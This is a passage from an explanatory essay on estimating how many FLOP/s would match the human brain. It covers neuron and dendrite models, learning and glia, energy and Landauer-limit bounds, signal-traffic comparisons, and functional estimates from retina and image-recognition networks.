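The size of the network shows what one architecture used to reach one level of accuracy, which may be far more than the neuron requires. Beniaguev and his colleagues called it an upper bound and released their data so that others could look for something smaller. The neuron also can't necessarily do everything the network can. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't be used as a supercomputer. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing the neuron directly by teaching a living one a task the network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

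In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) fitted the same data with a smaller model designed to resemble a neuron. It keeps a small set of memory values, each fading at its own rate. At every step, a small neural network combines the incoming signals with the current memories to update the memories, and the model computes its output from the updated values. The smallest version first adds up the inputs that lie near one another on a dendrite, so the network has to combine only a few dozen branch totals.

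| Model fitted to the simulated neuron | Adjustable parameters | AUC for spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 |
| The same, with branches | 8,104 | above 0.991 |
| The same, with branches, trimmed | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 |

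The required model size fell by a factor of nearly 2,000 with no loss of accuracy in predicting spikes. If each of the 5,329 parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the trimmed model needs about 1e7 FLOP/s. Simulating 1e11 neurons would then take about 1e18 FLOP/s, compared with 2e21 using the original network for each neuron.

Even 1e18 FLOP/s is probably too high an extrapolation from this cell. Layer 5 pyramidal neurons are among the largest in the cortex, and most neurons outside the cortex are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of inputs each. Multiplying 1e7 FLOP/s by the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives about 2e17 FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's range. The simulated neuron is much weaker evidence for 1e21 FLOP/s than it seemed in 2020.

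It does not support the simplest models either. When Spieler and colleagues varied their design, an accurate copy needed between 10 and 20 memory values, whereas an integrate-and-fire model has one. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the model simply added its inputs. The integrate-and-fire model's low score may exaggerate the gap, because the fitted version may never have reached its firing threshold. The smaller version of their design also relies on information about which inputs are neighbours, and does worse if that order is scrambled.

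However, all these models copy another model. If Hay's equations leave out something that matters in a living cell, every network trained on them leaves it out too.

### Dendrites

The success of the branched version fits an argument that Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. On this view, much of what dendrites do is add up a group of neighbouring inputs and pass the sum through a nonlinear function, one whose output is not proportional to its input. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a cell cannot have more of these groups than it has inputs, which limits the extra computation.

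A point model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and one nonlinear function. At one FLOP per addition and a generous 10 FLOPs per nonlinear function, that is 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs form ten groups of 100, each with its own nonlinear function, the groups need 1,100 FLOPs and the cell body another 20 to combine them, for a total of 1,120. Even one nonlinear function for every input would take only about 11 times as many FLOPs as the point model.

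The saving is less certain if the program counts synaptic events. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets on average one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to add. Recalculating 100 dendritic groups every millisecond would take about 1,000 FLOPs, or 1,000 times as many as adding the spikes, unless the program can skip a group while its inputs are inactive. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found the tree argument persuasive, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not.

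Other fitted models also suggest that simulating a neuron takes modest computing power. Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues (2003) found that a two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variation in a detailed pyramidal-cell model, compared with 82 percent for a one-layer network. Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) predicted the voltage of another model cell with over 90 percent accuracy by adding its inputs and applying one nonlinear function to the total. Some active processes in dendrites may even make the cell simpler to model by boosting distant inputs that would otherwise fade on the way to the cell body.

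Jason Moore and colleagues (2017) found that in living animals, dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during sleep and ten times as often during exploration. Spikes use scarce energy, so the dendritic ones presumably do something useful. A program that ran a calculation only when a dendritic spike occurred would still run far fewer calculations than one that updated every branch each millisecond.

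Human neurons may take more computing to imitate than the rat cell in these studies. Albert Gidon and colleagues reported in 2020 that dendrites in the human cortex produce a kind of electrical pulse that weakens as the input grows beyond the threshold. This could let one cell detect that exactly one of two inputs is active, which a single ReLU-type unit cannot do. Ido Aizenbud and colleagues (2026) attribute the greater functional complexity of human cortical neurons to the shape of their dendrites and to nonlinear effects at their synapses. If a human cell needed a copy ten times as large, the cortical figure above would rise to about 2e18 FLOP/s. But functional complexity does not measure the number of operations, so a more complex cell may not need a proportionally larger copy.

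There may also be a good reason for a brain to use complicated neurons. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks from Expressive Leaky Memory neurons and varied both the number of neurons and the complexity of each. They tested the networks on adding spoken digits and on predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. When the total number of parameters was fixed, networks of moderately complex neurons did better than networks of many simple neurons or a few very complex ones. With four times as many parameters on the text task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. Intermediate complexity also worked best when they fixed the number of FLOPs instead.

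This matters for estimating F in two ways. First, it makes evolution favouring complex neurons for their efficiency more plausible, although Spieler and colleagues caution that a parameter budget is not an energy budget. Second, it shows that a larger number of neurons can make up for less complexity within each one. Simple units performed better as their number grew, so a machine built from them could still match the brain's performance without copying its cells, though it might need more units and perhaps more FLOP/s.

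### Learning and the signals besides spikes

A process can be essential to thought and still add little to the total amount of computing. That amount depends on how many separate signals there are, how often they change and how much arithmetic each change takes.

The computing needed for learning is the hardest of these to estimate, because nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses. Some changes are rare. Studies of adult humans have found at most hundreds of new neurons a day, and over two weeks adult mice replace only 3 to 5 percent of their dendritic spines, where many synapses sit. Changes in synaptic strength happen faster. Short-term changes last from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, and some lasting changes depend on the order of spikes only a few milliseconds apart.

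If the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, there are 1e13 to 1e15 updates per second. The simplest rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to activity on its two sides, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the method behind most machine learning, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables so that new memories do not quickly erase old ones, and may multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Carlsmith settled on 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event, which gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, the same range as for transmission. The total would be far higher if a program had to update every synapse each millisecond (at least 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s), or if, as Konrad Kording suggested, the brain also learns by adjusting its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its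 synapses.

Neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter whole groups of neurons, probably add little to the computing required. Their effects last from hundreds of milliseconds to minutes, so a program can represent a signal to a whole group with one slowly changing number, though it must still apply that number to many cells. Neuropeptides, one large family of chemical signals, are also released rarely. A cell may need several hundred spikes to release one packet, and cells that release the hormone oxytocin do so about once every few seconds. If all 1e11 neurons released packets at that rate, they would release about 3e10 per second, hundreds of times fewer than the lowest count of synaptic events.

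Gap junctions have to be estimated differently, because current passes through them almost instantly and in proportion to the voltage difference between two cells. At each step, a program would have to subtract one voltage from the other, multiply by a constant and adjust both cells, which takes about four FLOPs per junction. With ten junctions on each neuron and steps of one millisecond, simulating all the brain's gap junctions would take about 2e15 FLOP/s. That is similar to the figure for integrate-and-fire neurons and much less than the figure for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Gap junctions would account for most of the total only if they were far more numerous, and in adult mammals they seem to be much scarcer than chemical synapses.

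The best evidence that glia process information concerns astrocytes, star-shaped cells that wrap around synapses and make up some 20 to 40 percent of the brain's glia. Yu Mu and colleagues (2019) found that astrocytes in zebrafish accumulate evidence that the animal's actions are having no effect, then trigger a change of behaviour. Astrocytes can respond to nearby neurons in about 120 milliseconds, but many of their calcium signals take seconds. Updating 3e10 astrocytes ten times a second, at 1,000 FLOPs per update, would take 3e14 FLOP/s. This figure could be too low, because calcium signals can stay within one small part of an astrocyte, and a model might have to track many parts separately.

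A mechanism that is slow or scarce would need unusually many calculations per signal to rival the synapses in total computation, and so far nobody has shown that any of these mechanisms needs that many. Still, none of these estimates proves that the mechanisms require little computation.

### Why experiments have not decided the matter

To find out what a neuron computes, an experimenter would want to choose the exact pattern of spikes at all of its thousands of synapses, in a living brain, and record the neuron's output. No existing method can do this. In tissue outside the body, researchers can use light to release neurotransmitter at single points on a dendrite, even in sequence, but they cannot create arbitrary patterns across the whole cell. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that there was no reliable way to measure a neuron's response to a specific pattern of synaptic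 input. Experiments may therefore miss effects in dendrites that appear only when particular synapses are active together.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, voltage imaging, which can detect single spikes, went from recording hundreds of neurons in 2008 to tens of thousands in 2025. But no method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal. Several different models often fit passive recordings equally well, so researchers have to stimulate or silence chosen cells to distinguish between them.

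Even with better data, we would not know how accurate a copy has to be. Neuroscientists disagree about when the timing of single spikes matters and when the average firing rate is enough. Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman altered one spike among millions in a large simulation, and within half a second the whole network was firing differently. Real brains keep working even though random noise constantly shifts their spikes, which suggests that a model need not reproduce every spike to the millisecond. Beniaguev's network may therefore have met a stricter standard than the brain's tasks require. Average accuracy, however, can be too lenient a standard. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus gave the example of a model that does well overall but misses a tiger hiding in the bushes.

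A model of a neuron should be tested on whether it preserves the neuron's contribution to behaviour, but in most of the brain nobody knows what that contribution is. One exception is a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Astrid Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different synaptic strengths and cell properties could produce similar rhythms. So a model can reproduce the rhythm without copying every property exactly. But Eve Marder, who has long studied the circuit, says that most models do not capture its smooth transitions from one mode of activity to another. Whether a simple model of this circuit is good enough therefore depends on whether it has to reproduce the rhythm or these transitions.

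No experiment has settled the question, so people rely on indirect arguments. Some experts expect neurons to be simple because they receive and send so little information. Carlsmith roughly estimates 10,000 to 100,000 bits in and 10 bits out each second. But processing a short input can take a lot of computation. Finding the prime factors of one number about 800 bits long, for example, took some 900 years of processor time. Others point out that human neurons look much like those of very simple animals, in which they presumably did simple jobs.

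Carlsmith concluded that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would probably be more than enough, and estimated that modeling the neurons' firing would take 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thought many computational neuroscientists with a view on the question would agree, though some of those he consulted were open to much higher figures. Many of those he consulted also told him that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, partly reflect gut feeling, the tradition people trained in and the hope that their own research is important.

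## What do the brain's energy use and signal traffic imply?

Two measurements of the brain can help estimate F, the computing power that would be enough to match it, even if nobody knows what a neuron computes. Carlsmith's limit method uses the brain's energy supply, about 20 watts, to derive a maximum for F. The communication method compares the signal traffic between neurons with the traffic inside computers.

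### The least energy that can erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always takes some energy. An AND gate, a basic component of computer chips, erases information when it combines two bits into one. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the output doesn't show which.

A computer stores each bit in the physical state of some component. Resetting a bit that could have been 0 or 1 halves the number of states the component might be in. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the possible states of the computer and its surroundings shrink overall, so the surroundings have to make up the loss by absorbing heat. The least heat that will do this is:

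E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, E is about 3e-21 joules. A brain that uses 20 joules per second can therefore erase at most 7e21 bits per second.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, made the same calculation and got 1.6e22, more than twice as much. He put the Landauer limit at body temperature at 1.3e-21 joules, which is too low by a factor of 2.3. He probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.30) instead of the natural logarithm (0.69), which would produce exactly this error.

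The 20-watt figure is generous. Carlsmith cites loose estimates that 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to tasks other than signalling, such as making proteins. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts only the 3.66 watts it assigns to electrical spiking and gets 1.2e21 elementary operations per second. Neither adjustment changes the maximum by more than a factor of ten.

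### From erasures to FLOP/s

For an ordinary computer, it is simple to convert a limit on erasures into a limit on FLOP/s, because a standard FLOP replaces two numbers with one and so erases at least as many bits as one number contains. Real circuits erase many more in the intermediate steps. The table shows how many FLOP/s an ideal computer could perform on the brain's energy supply under different assumptions. The last two rows are based on ATP, which releases about 25 kT per molecule.

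| Assumed for each FLOP | Maximum FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| One bit erased | 7e21 |
| Eight bits erased (one 8-bit number replaces two) | 9e20 |
| 512 bits erased (an efficient digital circuit for 8-bit multiplication) | 1e19 |
| One molecule of ATP used | 2e20 |
| Ten molecules of ATP used | 2e19 |

But the brain is not known to perform FLOPs. Carlsmith extends his comparison with the old bridge. If every brick needs a pound of mortar and the bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of it, 100,000 bricks are enough to replace the bridge, but only if it is made of brick. If it is made of steel, the builder can learn very little from the amount of mortar about how many bricks a replacement would need.

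To get a limit on F, we have to assume that the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP needed to match it. This assumption combines two claims, that the brain's smallest useful operation erases at least one bit on average and that one FLOP is enough to do that operation's work. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, whom Carlsmith consulted, expected both to be true, but neither follows from Landauer's principle.

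Reversible computing is the main objection to the first claim. An operation erases nothing if its inputs can be worked out from what remains. For example, a machine that adds 58 and 23 to get 81 can recover the 58 if it keeps the 23. In principle, any computation can run this way if the machine stores its intermediate results and then runs the steps backwards to clear them, which takes modestly more time and memory. A brain that worked like this could do any number of operations without reaching Landauer's limit. Paul Christiano pointed out that evolution might have relied on reversible operations from the start if cells could perform them, and Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought that some processes in the brain might be close to reversible.

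There are good reasons to doubt that the brain does much reversible computing. In Riedel's example, trillions of photons reach the eyes of a person dodging a flying rock, and the brain has to reduce them to one choice, left or right, discarding nearly everything else. A neuron's voltage also resets after each spike, which erases whatever information it held. And reversible operations save energy only in a machine that wastes almost none in other ways. A V100 chip would need to become about a billion times more efficient before Landauer's limit mattered. The brain is warm and noisy, and it moves chemicals by diffusion, which can't be undone without using energy. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* describes reversible computing as possible in principle but unlikely at the speeds that conventional processors need.

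The second claim fails if some process in the brain erases little information but takes a lot of arithmetic to imitate. Rahul Sarpeshkar calculated in 1998 that an analogue circuit can multiply two 8-bit values with four to eight transistors, while a digital circuit needs about 3,000. Neurons are partly analogue and might have similar shortcuts. Running Etay Hay's multi-compartment model for every neuron would take about 1e24 FLOP/s, more than 100 times the supposed maximum, although the brain runs on 20 watts. So the limit cannot apply to simulating the brain at every level of detail. At most, it applies to matching the brain's performance, where a program can omit details.

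### How far above the minimum the brain runs

Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7e21 FLOP/s. He gives more weight to how much energy the brain spends on each signal than to Landauer's principle. A typical spike in the cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, or 6e10 kT, to send what may be a single bit. For matching the brain to take more than 7e21 FLOP/s, a machine would need nearly 1e11 FLOPs to do the work of one such spike.

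Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998, from measurements of blowfly eyes, that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. *Brain activity and cognition* reports the result as 5e-14 joules per bit, "or equivalently" 10,000 molecules of ATP. The two figures are not equivalent, since 10,000 molecules release only about 1e-15 joules. Even 1e-15 joules per bit is more than 300,000 times Landauer's limit.

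Levy and Calvert (2021) give the most detailed accounting of the human cortex's energy use, in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They separate the energy neurons use to compute from the energy they use to send the results over long distances. In the study's preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they estimate that computation uses 0.1 watts and communication 3.5 watts. They also calculated that a neuron's computation takes 1e8 times as much energy per bit as the physical minimum.

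These findings greatly lower the estimate of how much computing the brain does. At Landauer's limit, 0.1 watts is enough for about 3e19 bit erasures per second. If the cortex is 1e8 times less efficient, it processes about 3e11 bits per second. However, the ratio of 35 depends on what counts as computation. Levy and Calvert treat spikes as communication, but communication and computation are hard to separate inside a dendrite, where signals combine as they travel.

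Sandberg reached a similar number in a different way, using Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf's simulations of networks of simple model neurons. They measured how quickly a small uncertainty about a network's state grew, and found that the network lost about one bit of information per neuron for each spike. With 1e11 neurons firing once a second, the brain would lose 1e11 bits per second, and erasing them would take at least 3e-10 watts. By this measure, the brain uses nearly 1e11 times the minimum energy.

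This does not mean that 1e11 FLOP/s is enough. The brain handles 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second, so even at one FLOP per event, a model would perform 100 to 10,000 FLOPs for every bit the brain erases. If Sandberg's estimate is even roughly right, the assumption of one erasure per FLOP is false. The maximum of 7e21 FLOP/s is probably still safe, but only because the brain uses far more energy than its erasures require.

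One group has claimed the opposite, that the brain has almost no room left to improve. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain's Landauer limit at 2.37 watts and its actual power for computing and communication at about 3 watts, only 1.26 times as much. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* calculates the limit by multiplying its largest estimate of the brain's computing power, 6.24e18 FLOP/s, by 128 bits per operation and by kT ln 2. The result is only as reliable as that estimate, which rests on the paper's extreme storage estimate. The paper's conservative storage estimate would give a limit of 0.003 watts, roughly a thousandth of the 3 watts. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* also cites the closeness of 2.37 to 3 as support for its estimates of storage and computing power. Laughlin's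 and Levy and Calvert's figures for energy per bit are strong evidence that the closeness is a coincidence.

Claims about the brain's efficiency often have this circular form. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* divides an assumed 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s by 20 watts to rate the brain at 5e13 to 5e15 operations per joule. It also warns that its figures for FLOPs and for Landauer's limit are not strictly comparable, because one FLOP involves many single-bit changes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats such limits as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware.

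In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that thinking machines were a long way off because a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about a trillion times the brain's power. Sandberg worked out the computing speed this implied. Computers then in use took about 25 billionths of a joule per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would power 4e20 operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. At 1e15 operations per second, the same computers would need 25 megawatts. A machine running at that speed would need only 1 kilowatt at the 1e12 FLOPs per joule that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes for hardware in 2026. Krauss's conclusion therefore depended on the value of F he had implicitly chosen.

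### From signal traffic to FLOP/s

Computers also spend much of their energy moving data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. If communication limits both brains and computers, it may be fairer to compare them by communication than by arithmetic. The brain's communication is also easier to estimate than its arithmetic, because spikes carry most of its long-distance signals.

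AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* makes the comparison with a benchmark for supercomputers. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. The benchmark gives a computer a large random network of points joined by links, called edges, and times how fast it can search outwards from a starting point until it has covered the network. A brain can't run this test. AI Impacts instead treats neurons as the points, synapses as the edges, and each spike that arrives at a synapse as one traversal:

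1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS

The fastest machine on the benchmark in late 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3e13, just inside the range.

To turn TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight leading supercomputers for which it had both figures. According to Carlsmith, they averaged 1.7e9 TEPS for each teraFLOP/s (1e12 FLOP/s), and all were fairly close to that ratio. If the brain had the same ratio, its computing power would be:

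- at the low end, 1.8e13 ÷ 1.7e9 = about 10,000 teraFLOP/s, or 1e16 FLOP/s
- at the high end, 6.4e14 ÷ 1.7e9 = about 380,000 teraFLOP/s, or 4e17 FLOP/s

TEPS is a less independent check on estimates based on computation than AI Impacts suggests. The brain's TEPS figure is just the count of synaptic events, and dividing it by the supercomputers' ratio amounts to assigning about 590 FLOPs to each event, compared with Carlsmith's upper value of 100. The only new evidence in the estimate is therefore the number 590, which comes from eight machines designed for other work.

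The networks in the benchmark also differ from the brain. Their points have 32 links each on average, while AI Impacts estimates that neurons have 3,600 to 6,400. It expects this difference to matter little, since the time a search takes depends mainly on the number of links. The benchmark's random networks are probably harder to search than the brain's, where many connections are local. A spike might also carry more information than one traversal, though one of the page's authors expected this to change the result by less than a factor of two. The larger doubt is whether the ratio would hold at all, because the balance between computing and communication in computers has changed over time and the best balance differs from task to task.

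Christiano suggested a more direct comparison. He assumed about 10 bits per spike and estimated the brain's traffic in bytes, which can be compared with the specifications of a V100 chip. The last column of the table scales the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s in proportion to each measure.

| Measure | Brain | V100 | FLOP/s for the brain, in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance traffic | 1e9 bytes/s | 3e11 bytes/s | 3e11 |
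| Short-distance traffic | 1e11 bytes/s | 1e12 bytes/s | 1e13 |
| Power | 20 watts | 300 watts | 7e12 |
| Memory | 1e14 to 1e15 bytes | 3e10 bytes | 3e17 to 3e18 |

The brain looks no more powerful than one V100 when judged by traffic alone, and Christiano's argument suggests 1e14 FLOP/s or less. A comparison of memory makes it look equivalent to thousands of V100s. The four measures disagree by up to seven orders of magnitude, so brains don't resemble chips closely enough for us to estimate one quantity from another.

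A better version of the argument would start from how evolution should have divided the brain's energy and space between computing and communicating. If the brain performed the equivalent of 1e20 FLOP/s but could send only 1e11 bytes per second to nearby neurons, it would probably have done better with less computing and more wiring. This reasoning would count against very high values of F. Nobody has yet worked out the trade-off in enough detail to say how strongly, and Carlsmith puts little weight on any of the communication estimates.

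### Ten bits per second

Far less information leaves the brain as behaviour than travels within it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. For each task, they worked out how many different actions a person could have taken, allowed for some being more likely than others, and expressed the result in bits per second. They ignored variations that make no difference to the task, such as exactly how hard a typist hits a key.

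A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a similar rate. The cube has about 4.3e19 arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. A champion who did this in about 5.5 seconds took in roughly 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister contrasted these rates with the roughly 1e9 bits per second that the senses collect, and asked why the brain needs billions of neurons to process 10 bits per second.

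In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the figure leaves out the control of the body, most of which happens without awareness. For example, a typist also has to stay upright and keep correcting the movements of ten fingers. The figure better describes the rate of deliberate choices.

Similar figures had appeared before. Sandberg mentions the view that what matters is conscious bandwidth, perhaps 40 bits per second or less. He also mentions a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that people may learn only about a gigabit in a lifetime. A gigabit is about a millionth of the storage that one byte per synapse would provide, even with the lowest synapse count.

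A rate of 10 bits per second does not imply that a machine could match a person with very little computing, because the number of bits in an answer does not limit the work of finding it. A chess player with 30 legal moves conveys at most five bits by choosing one, whether they pick at random or search a billion positions first. Conversely, a program can fill a screen with millions of random dots per second and do hardly any work for each. To get from 10 bits per second to a value of F, we would need to know how many operations the brain performs for each bit of behaviour, which is as hard to find out as F itself.

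## Can a brain region that machines already imitate serve as a yardstick?

Machines already do some of the jobs that particular parts of the brain do, such as detecting edges or recognising objects, and it is easy to measure how much computing they use. Carlsmith's functional method starts from such a machine and scales up:

F = FLOP/s of a machine that does one region's job ÷ that region's share of the brain

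If a machine does the work of 1 percent of the brain with 1e12 FLOP/s, F is 1e14. The calculation doesn't depend on a theory of what a synapse or a neuron computes, so it could work even if the signal counts are badly wrong.

The formula needs the region's share of the brain's computing, which nobody can measure, so other measures have to stand in for it. The usual ones disagree because brain tissue is uneven. The cerebellum has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but only about 10 percent of its mass. If a machine could do the cerebellum's job with 1e12 FLOP/s, the whole-brain estimate F would be about 1.2e12 FLOP/s based on neurons and 1e13 based on mass. The other candidates are volume, synapses and energy use.

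### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system. Its output comes from about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treated each of these cells as reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina would take:

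1e6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1e9 instructions per second

He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. That gives 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's books use the same estimate for the retina but scale it to the brain differently. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his 1988 book scaled by neuron count and got 1e13. He switched to volume for the later book because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Even the 1988 result is higher than a plain neuron count would give. The 1998 text lists 1e8 neurons in the retina and 1e11 in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which makes F only 1e12. Getting 1e13 requires a ratio of 10,000, which means leaving out the retina's light-sensitive cells or making some other allowance.

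The volume ratio is also uncertain. Rahul Sarpeshkar's measurements put the retina at about 0.4 cubic centimetres, so the brain is only about 4,000 times as large and F falls to 4e12. Sandberg objected to using volume at all because the two tissues differ in structure, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that evolution can use the same energy and material to produce a few large neurons or many small ones, which would make the amount of tissue a better guide than the number of cells.

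Moravec's estimate of 1e14 instructions per second allows 1,000 for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons. He accepted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for very efficient programs that imitate the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons. His essay *ripples and puddles* adds that modeling every neuron would need more computing, "maybe a lot". The 1e14 figure is therefore an estimate for doing the brain's tasks, and it does not conflict with much higher estimates for simulating its cells.

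Moravec offered two further checks, both weak. The first uses the ratio of memory to speed in computers, which had long been about one byte for each instruction per second. If each of the brain's 1e14 synapses holds one byte, that ratio again implies 1e14 instructions per second. But the ratio reflected what computer buyers tended to choose, and it has not lasted. A V100 chip performs about 3,000 FLOP/s for each byte of its memory. *When will computer hardware*, which contains the same retina calculation, uses computer chess as the second check. Chess is a doubtful guide because the brain did not evolve to play it. Carlsmith gives a more extreme example, in which multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head uses a great many spikes, but the task requires only one FLOP.

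### Networks trained on retinal recordings

Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to the light level, and responds when an expected flash fails to appear. In *Multiplexed computations in retinal ganglion cells of a single type*, Deny, Ferrari and colleagues (2017) found that even rat ganglion cells of one type encode different things depending on their distance from a moving object. Cells close to the object encode its position, while distant cells largely ignore its position and encode something else.

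A stricter standard is to predict the signals that ganglion cells send. According to the review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), deep neural networks currently predict these signals best, and two layers of processing may not be enough for moving natural scenes. Carlsmith worked out how much computing two such networks use.

*Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* (Batty, Merel and colleagues, 2017) describes trained networks that carry information from one time-step to the next. They predicted the responses of primate retinal cells to natural images better than standard statistical models did. By Carlsmith's account, they captured about 80 percent of the explainable variance, the part of a cell's activity that repeats when the same images are shown again. The first layer has 50 units, each combining 961 pixels with 50 values from the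 previous time-step. The second has 50 units that combine 100 values each. That comes to about 56,000 multiply-and-add operations every 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 1e8 FLOP/s.

Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict the responses of salamander ganglion cells. Its predictions correlated with the recorded responses at more than 0.7, close to the maximum of 0.8 that the cells' own reliability allows. The network uses about 2e10 FLOP/s. Most of this computation is in the first layer, which all the cells share, so modeling more cells adds little computation. If one network modeled 2,500 cells, it would use about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell.

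For a million ganglion cells, the two networks imply 1e14 and 1e13 FLOP/s, compared with Moravec's estimate of 1e9. The table scales all three estimates to the whole brain.

| Measure of share | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 1e9 | From Maheswaranathan's 1e13 | From Batty's 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
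| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |

Each estimate of the brain's computing power changes by up to three orders of magnitude depending on how we measure the region's share of the brain, and by four or five depending on which machine we compare with the region.

The two right-hand columns also depend on how many cells can share a network. Experiments usually record 5 to 15 cells at a time, and at that scale the salamander network uses about 2e9 FLOP/s per cell, 200 times the value in the table. Batty and colleagues designed the primate network to share features across neurons, but Carlsmith had no clear way to divide its computation among them, so he assigned all of it to a single cell. If ten cells used one network, the last column would fall almost tenfold.

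Other gaps could push the estimates up. The networks received small black-and-white images from a narrow range of scenes, and Carlsmith notes that they did not reproduce adaptation or the correlations between cells. However, *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* reports that adding sideways connections reproduced adaptation to contrast, and the network in *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* captures the cells' correlated noise. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can describe adaptation to light, which suggests that this kind of adaptation needs little computing.

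### Image recognition and the visual cortex

Carlsmith also applies the method using networks that classify photographs. EfficientNet-B2, which its designers optimised to use few operations, takes about 1e9 FLOP to sort an image into one of 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses include the right label about 95 percent of the time, similar to the best human annotator's result in one test. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 1e10 FLOP/s.

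The visual cortex has very roughly 1e9 to 1e10 neurons, or 1 to 10 percent of the brain's total. But it does much more than classify photographs, and the network is still worse than people at some aspects of that task. Carlsmith therefore had to guess what fraction of the visual cortex's capacity goes into tasks like image classification, and how many times more computing a fully human-level classifier would need.

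| Estimate | Capacity used for classifying | Share of the whole brain | Extra computing for human level | F in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 1% of V1, the first visual area of the cortex | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

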